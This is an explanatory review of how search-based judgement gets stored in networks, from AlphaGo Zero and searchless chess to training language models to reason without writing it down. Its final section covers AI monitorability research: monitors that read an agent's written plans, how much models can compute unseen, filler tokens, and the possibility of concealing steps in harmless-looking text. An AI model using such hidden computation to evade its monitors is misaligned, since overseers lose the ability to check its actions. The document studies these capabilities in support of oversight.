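A neural network quickly estimates from the board position how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In the first version, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations for every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In a chess example from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), the network favours a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and spends more of its time on a safer move.

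The search usually chooses better moves than the network does by itself. DeepMind therefore trained the network to predict the search's choices, along with the winner of each game. The program then searched again with the improved network and found still better moves for the network to learn. The final version repeated this loop for about 40 days and 29 million games.

Go and chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of the time. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search. Without search, its network played the move it gave the highest probability and reached 3,055. That was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had stored about as much skill in the network as the earlier program had with search, but adding search still made the network more than 2,000 points stronger.

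The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two halves of this process direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization looks for the best answer to the case at hand, for example by comparing particular sequences of moves. Amortized optimization learns a function from cases to answers, then applies that function to each new case. Direct optimization can improve an answer with more computation, whereas the quality of an amortized answer depends mainly on training.

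A commentary on Millidge's essay, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, points out that planning and learned judgements can improve each other. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, the planner starts from learned judgements and skips branches that look unpromising, and its planning produces better examples to learn from.

### Chess without search

Chess researchers have since tested how much of a search a network can store. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained networks to predict these evaluations. The largest network chose moves by evaluating each legal option, without looking further ahead.

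The network reached an Elo rating of 2,299 in a tournament among programs, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had taught it. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. It also solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles in a test, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in training. The network had learned to handle new positions, though not as well as Stockfish could with search.

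This training also shows how much computing time learning can take. The evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate the legal moves in one position at the same setting, so it could have chosen roughly 510 million moves in that time. Even if training and running the network took no time at all, it would have to play more moves than that before it saved any computing time.

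Later networks that played without search were stronger. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network that reached a rating of 2,347 by playing its top-ranked move, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from what they describe as the strongest network of this kind, the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero's network, rated 2,374. They raised its rating by about 17 points (margin of error about 8) by letting it play against itself without search.

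They did this because a network trained to imitate a search may not play well without one. A sharp attack may be the best move only for a player who can calculate what comes next. Without search, the network also reaches positions that a searching player would have avoided, so it has had less training on them.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy on chess puzzles alone. It stored better answers to puzzles, and its accuracy on them rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it became worse at the game as a whole, with its playing strength falling by 258 points.

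Some researchers call these networks grandmaster-level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the label in its title, and its evidence from play against a person is a 5–0 result against someone rated a little over 2,100. Whether the label fits depends heavily on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people and 2,299 against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", and note that nobody has tested such a network in long games under tournament conditions.

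The best chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, on a scale that isn't directly comparable with the ones above. Better stored judgement helps these engines too. The network design in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) added more than 100 points to Leela's rating when it was searching.

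Braun's chess program, published in September 2026, provides a direct measure of how much each increase in search improves play. The network is small and was trained for only two and a half days, so its rating without search is well below the best. The table gives the same network's rating with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
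| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches add more than the next 9,900 combined. Keramati and colleagues' rule would therefore favour a little thinking in most positions and a lot only where taking longer sacrifices little.

### What a stored policy gets wrong

Stored judgement is most reliable when the consequences of a move are close, which an average rating doesn't show. The Leela chess network that Miłosz and colleagues started from finds a forced checkmate in one move 99.9 per cent of the time, in three moves 92.6 per cent of the time, and in five moves only 58.0 per cent of the time. Search can therefore add the most when the consequences are several moves away.

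Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more surprising kind of mistake in another Leela network by reading off which move it would choose at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the last layers replaced it with a quieter one. The winning move often gave up a piece, and the network had learned to prefer safe play, which works in most positions but failed in these rare ones. The search used to train the network would have put nearly all its weight on the winning move in these positions.

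These puzzles also complicate Millidge's distinction. Some of his readers objected that a network might carry out something like a search inside its layers, and earlier work on this same network had found signs of this. The network represents moves it predicts later in a line of play, and interfering with those representations changes its choice. Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs in the puzzles the network got wrong, which suggests that it had looked ahead successfully but its learned preference for safe moves had overridden the result. When they weakened that preference by adjusting the network's internal activity, it chose the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

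## How is a language model trained to answer without written reasoning?

Developers can train a language model to directly give the answer it would otherwise reach slowly through written reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the move that a slow search would choose. They can train the model on questions and answers without the reasoning, remove the reasoning a few tokens at a time, or replace its words with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

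The multiplication problem 12 × 34 can illustrate all of these. The written reasoning is 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then 48 + 360 = 408.

### Training on the answers alone

In output distillation, a model answers many questions with written reasoning. Developers then delete the reasoning and fine-tune the same model on the questions and answers. For 12 × 34, the model would write out every step, but the training example would contain only the question and "408".

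Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* on Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their procedure needs no answer key. For questions with a short answer, they ran the model several times on each question and kept the majority answer, so they would keep 408 if the model got it six times out of eight. They discarded questions with no majority. When the model had to judge which of two texts was better, they swapped the order and discarded the example if the verdict changed.

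The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or for the judging task, the percentage of verdicts that agreed with people's.

| Task | Direct answer before training | With written reasoning | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Questions that include a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
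| Judging two texts | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The method worked well on the first four tasks. In the judging task, the model originally used about 2,100 tokens of reasoning, because it listed criteria and scored the texts on each one separately. After training, it gave its verdict in 4 tokens.

On three tasks the trained model did better than the written reasoning it had learned from. Filtering is one reason, since a majority vote is more reliable than a single attempt. Without the filter, accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5 per cent instead of 98. Practising the task also helped. When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5 per cent, so much of the rise from 30 to 98 per cent did not depend on reasoning.

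The training didn't help on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. About 57 per cent of the training answers were right, so errors in them can't explain an accuracy of 7 per cent.

The difference probably comes from what the reasoning does. In the first two tasks, the model rephrased the question before answering, and in the third it rewrote the question without the misleading opinion. Examples of good answers can teach a model to read a question differently. But the answer "408" gives very little information about 48 and 360, so a model trained only on answers has to discover the calculation for itself.

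### Removing a few tokens at a time

Stepwise internalization gives the model more help by removing its written reasoning gradually. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first fine-tuned a model to write out its full reasoning, then kept training it while deleting more and more tokens from the beginning of that reasoning. They wrote all numbers backwards, so 12 × 34 became 21 × 43, which lets the model start with the units and carry towards the larger digits, as a person does on paper.

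| Stage | What the model learns to write after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At stage 0, the model writes 48 and 360 (backwards) before 408. By stage 2, it has to add 48 to 360 without having written 48. At stage 6, it writes only the answer.

To put the training objective in symbols, call the question x, the reasoning tokens z₁ to zₘ, and the answer y. At stage 0, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

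Loss = −log P(z₁ … zₘ, y | x)

P is the probability that the model gives to exactly that text after the question, so a smaller loss means that the model is more likely to write it. Once the researchers have removed s tokens, the loss becomes:

Loss = −log P(zₛ₊₁ … zₘ, y | x)

Training gradually removes the written reasoning, beginning with its first tokens, and leaves the answer unchanged. Deng and colleagues usually removed eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data). The reasoning for multiplying two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so removing all of it at that rate takes about 31 epochs.

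Each removal suddenly changes what the model should write, which can wreck the training. The researchers took three precautions:

- The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, keeps running statistics about earlier adjustments. These are misleading after a removal, so the researchers reset them each time.
- In about 2 per cent of cases, they removed one or more extra tokens, which gave the model some early practice at the next stage.
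- They removed tokens from the beginning and not the end. They suspect that early steps are easier to internalize because the model can spread that work over all the positions in the question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, which leaves only a few positions before the answer.

Leaving out any one of these made the results on seven-digit multiplication much worse, and so did removing 16 tokens per epoch. Even with all of them, success could depend on the model's random starting point. In two attempts at nine-digit multiplication that differed only in that respect, one model learned to answer directly and the other failed.

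In 2024, GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy, 11 times as fast as when it wrote out the steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, its accuracy was 29 per cent on four-digit numbers and zero on nine-digit ones. An earlier method, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to predict the internal activity of another model that was reasoning in words. The trained model was 97 per cent accurate on four-digit numbers but only 10 per cent accurate on five-digit ones.

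School mathematics was harder. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

| Model | Written reasoning | Direct answer, ordinary training | Direct answer, stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Stepwise internalization closed about 60 per cent of the accuracy gap between direct answers and written reasoning for GPT-2 Small, but only about 7 per cent for Phi-3. Mistral scored 51 per cent with the method, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-4, then a leading model, without written reasoning. The comparison favours the method because Mistral had trained on 378,000 similar problems, while GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt.

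Training set size also affects the comparison between these results and the 7 per cent from output distillation, for which Yu and colleagues had only about 7,500 problems. Mistral reached 38 per cent when trained on questions and answers alone, so gradually removing the reasoning accounts for 13 points of its final score.

GPT-2 Small reached its limit on eleven-digit numbers, where its accuracy fell to zero once it had to answer without written reasoning. When the researchers stopped removing reasoning tokens partway, it was still right more than 70 per cent of the time and four times as fast as with full reasoning. Developers can therefore train a model to do part of a calculation internally and write out the rest.

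### What the network learns

A model that answers "408" directly need not be working out 48 and 360 internally. It could produce the answer one digit at a time:

- Units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8.
- Tens: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4.

The middle digits of a longer product are the hardest, because each depends on many pairs of digits as well as the carry.

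Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used stepwise internalization to train a network with only two layers on four-digit multiplication, then examined its internal workings to see what it had learned. The network answered every test question correctly. With ordinary training, the same network got fewer than 1 per cent of the answers entirely right. It learned to produce the first few digits and the last one, but never the four in between.

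A deeper network, with twelve layers, failed in the same way. Two layers are evidently enough to represent a solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

The successful network relied on attention, the part of each layer that lets a model use information from earlier positions in the text. In the first layer, the network used attention to select pairs of digits, and it stored information about their products at various positions. To write each digit of the answer, it used attention in the second layer to retrieve the products it needed from those positions. When multiplying four-digit numbers, for example, the hundreds digit depends on units × hundreds, tens × tens and hundreds × units, along with the products from lower places that determine the carry.

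The written steps multiplied all of one number by a single digit of the other at a time and kept a running total, but the network grouped pairs of digits by the part of the answer they affect. Training on the written steps helped the network find this different method.

Bai and colleagues then tried to give the same help without any written reasoning. They trained the network to give the answer and, at the same time, to predict the sum of the relevant products and the carry for each digit (10 for the tens digit of 12 × 34). It reached 99 per cent accuracy. The written steps therefore seem to help mainly by directing training towards the right intermediate results, and another signal can also do this if someone knows what those results are.

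*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a single line, which separates digits that have to be combined. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. This explains well why multiplication is hard for language models in particular, though they still have to read their questions as a line of text.

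### Why the number of layers matters

If a calculation has ten steps that each depend on the one before, and each layer can do only one step, a model needs ten layers to finish it in a single forward pass. With fewer layers, it has to write down some of the intermediate results.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues worked this out exactly for a problem called parity in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026). A model reads a row of 0s and 1s and has to say whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. An earlier proof by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki implies that standard training on questions and answers can do little better than guessing unless the number of examples or training steps grows extremely fast with the length of the row.

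Suppose the answer depends on 16 positions. The written reasoning groups them into 8 pairs and records whether each pair contains an odd or even number of 1s. It then combines the 8 results into 4, the 4 into 2, and the 2 into the answer, for a total of 15 results on 4 levels. Huang and colleagues begin training with all 15 visible, then hide one level at a time, starting with the results for the 8 pairs. Each time they hide a level, another layer of the network starts doing the next stage of the calculation.

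They proved that for k positions, this takes log₂ k layers and log₂ k stages of training, so 16 positions take four of each. They also proved that the number of examples needed grows at a manageable rate. When they trained a four-layer network on rows of 30 digits, its error jumped each time they hid a level, then quickly fell. The network ended with 100 per cent accuracy, and attention in each layer had settled on the two results that the layer needed to combine.

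In this design, 32 positions would need a fifth layer, so a four-layer network would have to write something down. The number of layers limits the number of levels but not the number of results, because one layer can work out all 8 pairs at once. This helps explain how GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, could do without 246 tokens of reasoning. Writing the answer also helped somewhat, since the model ran its layers again for every digit and could see the digits it had already written.

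Huang and colleagues partly built the match between layers and levels into their proof. They fixed in advance which layer would handle which level and restricted what each position could attend to. They also left blank tokens where the reasoning had been, which gave the network extra positions for computation. An ordinary language model might divide the task differently.

It might also need fewer layers. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that stepwise internalization can teach parity to a network with only one layer. Their network adds up the digits that count and then applies a fixed function that gives 0 for an even total and 1 for an odd one. The number of layers a problem requires therefore depends on how much a single layer can do. (Each team describes its proof as the first of its kind.)

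Tsilivis and colleagues also tested networks on a task that resembles moving the hand of a clock. The clock might have 7 hours. The model reads 25 numbers, each of which moves the hand forward by that many hours, and then has to say where the hand ends up. The written reasoning gives the hand's position after every move. Networks learned the task easily with written reasoning and not at all from questions and answers alone. Stepwise internalization often succeeded in networks with four layers, and sometimes in networks with one.

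For the same number of parameters, making the layers wider helped more than adding layers. Networks with 25 layers, one for each move, did poorly. This is probably because the moves can be added in any order, so the network doesn't have to follow the hand around the clock. A problem can therefore need far fewer layers than it has written steps. The number it needs depends on how many steps must still happen in sequence after the network has found the best way to group them.

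Networks had more trouble with clocks of 11 or 13 hours than with clocks of 14, 15 or 16. A network can handle a 15-hour clock by tracking a 3-hour clock and a 5-hour clock separately, because the two positions together determine the position on the larger clock. A 13-hour clock can't be split this way because 13 is prime. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but they have not proved it.

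Internalization also made the networks less reliable on unfamiliar questions. The researchers tested them on sequences whose totals were distributed differently from those in training. Networks that wrote out every position did almost as well as before, but those that had internalized the steps often did much worse. In the runs the researchers followed over time, accuracy on these sequences fell as they removed more of the reasoning.

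Mixing the training data partly solves the problem. The researchers trained a network on examples with different amounts of reasoning, instead of removing the reasoning in stages, and each example included a hint about how long the response should be. The network could then answer directly or write out every step, and it handled the unfamiliar sequences better when it wrote out the steps.

### Replacing words with vectors

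If a problem needs more layers than a model has, the model can run its layers several times without writing words. In latent chain of thought, the model feeds a vector from its last layer into the next forward pass in place of a token. For 12 × 34, the model might produce one vector in place of "48" and another in place of "360", then write "408".

Three methods differ mainly in how they train these vectors. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, describe them as follows:

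- Coconut replaces the written steps with vectors in stages, and checks only the final answer. Nothing requires the first vector to have anything to do with 48.
- CODI also trains the model to match a teacher that reasons in words. At one chosen position, the model's internal activity has to resemble the teacher's.
- SIM-CoT adds a second network that tries to recover each written step from the corresponding vector, so the first vector would have to contain enough information to reconstruct "48". The second network is needed only during training.

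According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), supervising each step in this way makes training more stable.

These methods match written reasoning in very small models but fall behind in larger ones. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. LOTUS is Fan and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Written reasoning | Direct answer | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7 | 19.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
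| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5 | 38.3 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

The gap between written reasoning and CODI with SIM-CoT grows from 0.1 points to 2.3 and then 9.2. The largest model still does much better with the vectors than when it answers directly, but it does better still when it writes its reasoning in words.

LOTUS gives the model 150 extra positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of reasoning. The model runs all of these positions through its layers at the same time, adds the resulting vectors to the original inputs, and runs the layers again, for a total of six loops. During training, the vectors from the last loop have to predict the tokens of the written reasoning. For 12 × 34, the first block would have to predict the step that gives 48, and the second block the step that gives 360. When the model answers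 a real question, it goes straight from the vectors to the answer.

With the same 150 positions, models trained with two loops solved 14.6 per cent of the problems, those with four solved 52.6 per cent, and those with six solved 70.0 per cent. This fits the idea that the reasoning has to happen in sequence, so that extra positions can't make up for too few passes through the layers. But that can't fully explain the results, because the model with two loops did much worse than one that answered directly (38.3 per cent). Having to predict every reasoning step without enough loops to work it out may have done some harm.

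The 3-billion-parameter model spent an average of 133 milliseconds per problem on unwritten reasoning, compared with 339 on written reasoning. When the researchers trained it on reasoning in full sentences instead of short equations, it solved 68.1 per cent of problems with unwritten reasoning and 68.4 per cent with written reasoning, and the unwritten reasoning took about a seventh of the time.

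Fan and colleagues chose six blocks because 99 per cent of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps. Harder problems can take hundreds of steps, and nobody knows in advance how many blocks to allow. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear whether the gap would stay closed in larger models.

### Harder problems

In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten a model's written reasoning on competition mathematics. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on long solutions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In one approach, they trained it on the full reasoning but cut its reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens when it answered. The model then wrote more after the cutoff, which offset much of the reduction in length.

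They also shortened the reasoning gradually during training, as in stepwise internalization, and found little benefit. They point out that reasoning in competition mathematics is long and varied. Every multiplication follows the same layout, so removing the first eight tokens always removes the same part of the calculation. In a competition problem, those tokens might belong to a good idea, a false start or a restatement of the question, so the model has nothing consistent to internalize.

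After a reasoning model finishes its reasoning, it usually writes a tidy solution for the reader. Among the shortened versions, these solutions worked best for training a smaller model. They gave a better balance of accuracy and length than the shortened reasoning did, and they also beat ordinary summaries of the same length. The smaller model still wrote out its steps, but without the detours.

It is also unclear how much of the reasoning a model needs to see during training. Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati designed an experiment on this in *Masked Distillation* (ICML 2026). The teacher is a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, and the student has half a billion. During training, the student sees the problem along with 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's reasoning, and learns to produce the solution. For comparison, other students learn the full reasoning. The problems come from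 GSM8K and from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

The design also compares training a student to copy solutions the teacher wrote with having it write its own and learn to match the probabilities the teacher would have given each token. A student that only copies never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Testing both students on unfamiliar problems can help show whether each has learned a general method or the patterns in its training set.

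The most promising result with larger models comes from a task with much less arithmetic. Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, trained models with 24 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions about documents up to several hundred pages long. The written reasoning listed the most relevant pages, in order, with the evidence from each.

Veselka did not remove this reasoning in stages. He trained a model to write it, then moved the original model's weights only part of the way towards the new ones:

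New weights = original weights + α × (trained weights − original weights)

With α at 0.5, the 24-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning for 77 per cent of questions and used 1,637 tokens on average. With α at 0.25, it stopped writing out its reasoning and used 132 tokens, but kept the improvement in accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model, treated the same way, scored 58.3 on a standard test of document understanding, compared with 57.0 for a model seven times its size.

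To check that the models were using what they had learned from the reasoning, Veselka included a marker in the instructions of the training examples that contained reasoning. Leaving out the marker at test time lowered the larger model's score by 3.8 points and the smaller one's by 2.1, although neither was writing out its reasoning, so the marker affects the models' internal processing. But some of the drop may have come from giving the models instructions they had rarely seen, since 95 per cent of the training examples with and without reasoning included the marker. Models trained on the same answers without the reasoning also scored lower, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself helped.

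Searching a document may be easier to internalize than competition mathematics because much of the search can happen in parallel. A model can compare many pages with the question in the same layer, whereas each step of a proof often depends on the one before.

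## How much can current models work out without writing it down?

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published this result on 2 December 2026. The best model it had tested earlier could solve problems rated at about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model takes.

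AISI tracks this because companies often use one model to monitor another. The monitor reviews an AI agent's actions and the text in which it plans (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anything the agent works out without writing is missing from that text. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

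### The no-CoT time horizon

A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff reported this figure for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Their team used 43 benchmarks (standard sets of questions) on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and topics related to AI safety. Some questions needed a single token, while others needed a longer answer or several rounds of action.

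The researchers wrote prompts for each benchmark to stop the model from reasoning before it answered, and restricted its output format to leave no room for working.

The researchers also needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. The horizons therefore depend partly on a model's estimates, but the trend was roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured human times.

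Models succeed less often on questions that take people longer. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to this decline. If t is the human time for a question and h is the model's horizon, the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

The number b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any b. For example, if h is 3 minutes and b is 1, a model would solve 86 per cent of questions that take people 30 seconds and 14 per cent of those that take 18 minutes.

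GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. The team estimated this interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random samples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs.

They also measured difficulty without using human times. o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, tried each question eight times, and they used the length of its shortest successful reasoning as the measure. GPT-5.5 could directly answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini had to write 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days.

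With written reasoning, progress has been about twice as fast. An earlier study of software tasks by Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 182 days. At that rate, it grows about sixteenfold in two years, compared with about fourfold if it doubles every 373 days. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. However, the two studies used different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

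Memorization could make the no-CoT horizon too high. A person may need several minutes to work out something that a model has memorized, much as an adult may remember that 2 + 3 is 5 without counting. The benchmarks include some factual questions. Ward and colleagues think the horizon still tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly, because many of the other questions require a lot of reasoning.

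Forcing short answers could make the measured horizon too low. Developers train reasoning models to write before they answer, so when these models have to answer at once, they may do worse than they're able to. A model might also learn to conceal steps in harmless-looking text, which this test wouldn't detect. Ward and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound on how much a model could work out unseen. They don't claim that current models are hiding anything, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

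Ward and colleagues calculated that the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continued. Astra's 40 minutes in 2026 isn't directly comparable with those numbers, because AISI tested only mathematics and used strong students as its baseline. AISI's earlier figure of 6 minutes is a better comparison. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings, which is about 2.8 years' progress at 373 days per doubling, or 1.8 years' at 246 days, the fastest rate that Ward and colleagues found for any one subject. If the 6-minute model was recent, Astra is far above the earlier trend.

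### Meaningless text that helps

Some models do better with extra text before the answer, even if that text is meaningless. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with such text, called filler tokens, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. In the main comparison, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. It was the same for every question, so it gave no information about any of them. Each prompt also included ten solved examples.

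One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and another was to work out an expression with five to seven nested operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
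| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Baherwani and colleagues put the gains at up to 13 percentage points. They also recorded a 30-point rise for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent, but warn of possible selection effects. The researchers could insert the filler themselves for most models, but Opus 4.6 had to write its own. If a model writes the filler properly on only some questions, the two percentages may not cover comparable sets of answers.

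Filler tokens might help because each one passes through all the layers, giving the model another position where it can compute. In a multiplication, the model could hold the products of two different pairs of digits at separate positions, then use both to produce the answer. But fixed filler can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, as a written "1,410" does, so it allows more parallel calculations without adding sequential steps.

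This can't be the whole explanation. In one multiplication test, the researchers prevented the filler positions from using any information from the question, and Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler. The benefit there can't have come from computing the answer at those positions. Filler can also change how a model responds. Qwen3.5-397B normally got about 91 per cent of the multiplications right, but almost none when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because it wrote long answers instead of short ones.

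The type of filler affects accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, but better when it contained ten. Animal names helped this model count the variables in a piece of code much more than Fibonacci numbers did. The researchers recovered more than 90 per cent of this difference in accuracy by copying the model's internal activity in roughly the first 30 of its 94 layers from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. The benefit evidently begins early in the forward pass, but it is unclear what the model is computing there.

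In another test, filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 follow a secondary instruction that depended on a property of an answer it hadn't yet written, and didn't make it less accurate on its main task.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect through training but failed. They rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers and let it choose its filler. On multiplication, the model soon settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet, but after training, using filler had no lasting advantage over answering without it. Fine-tuning didn't produce a lasting advantage either. Stepwise internalization did teach small models to multiply directly, but it starts from text that contains the intermediate results. Filler contains none, so the model has much less to learn from.

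Even where filler helps, it helps far less than written reasoning does on the same problems.

### Counting the steps between words

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. One person would do them one after another, but four people could each add a pair, two of them could then add the four results in pairs, and one could add the last two numbers. That is still seven additions, but only three steps have to happen one after another.

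Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, count the steps in a language model in the same way. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations that the model can run without passing through readable text. They illustrate it with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Steps that have to happen in order | Depth |
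|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply the input by a weight; replace a negative result with zero | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply by weights; add four products in pairs, which takes two steps; replace a negative result with zero | 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights; add four products in pairs, which takes two steps | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

If the network wrote its output as a word and then read the word back, the count would start again from zero.

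For Google's Gemma 3 models, the count is 4,490 steps for the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. Each step is a single small operation, such as one addition or multiplication, so 11,662 steps are far less than 11,662 lines of reasoning. These figures are upper limits, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same result, and training may not have taught the model to use all its steps well.

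Depth grows slowly with model size and text length. The largest Gemma model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps to the smallest model's depth and 20 to the largest's.

Latent chain of thought replaces written words with vectors. If nobody can read the vectors, the chain of unreadable computation continues through all the layers again for each one, so 100 vectors make it roughly 100 times as long. The length of this chain therefore depends heavily on what counts as readable.

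Sheffield and colleagues first proposed rules for this in September 2026. For a model's output to break the chain, the model must have first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The output must still consist of tokens that got their meaning from that training, which rules out vectors and most newly invented tokens. Developers must not have directly modified the model to use familiar tokens as a code for something else, such as its own internal activity. They must not have trained it by passing corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were continuous quantities.

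With these rules, a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it, from its design and the plan for training and using it. But ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change the calculated depth, so a model that has learned to write illegible reasoning has the same depth as one that writes clearly. Stepwise internalization doesn't change it either, even though the model learns to do inside its layers what it used to write down. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to supplement direct tests of what a model can do without writing.

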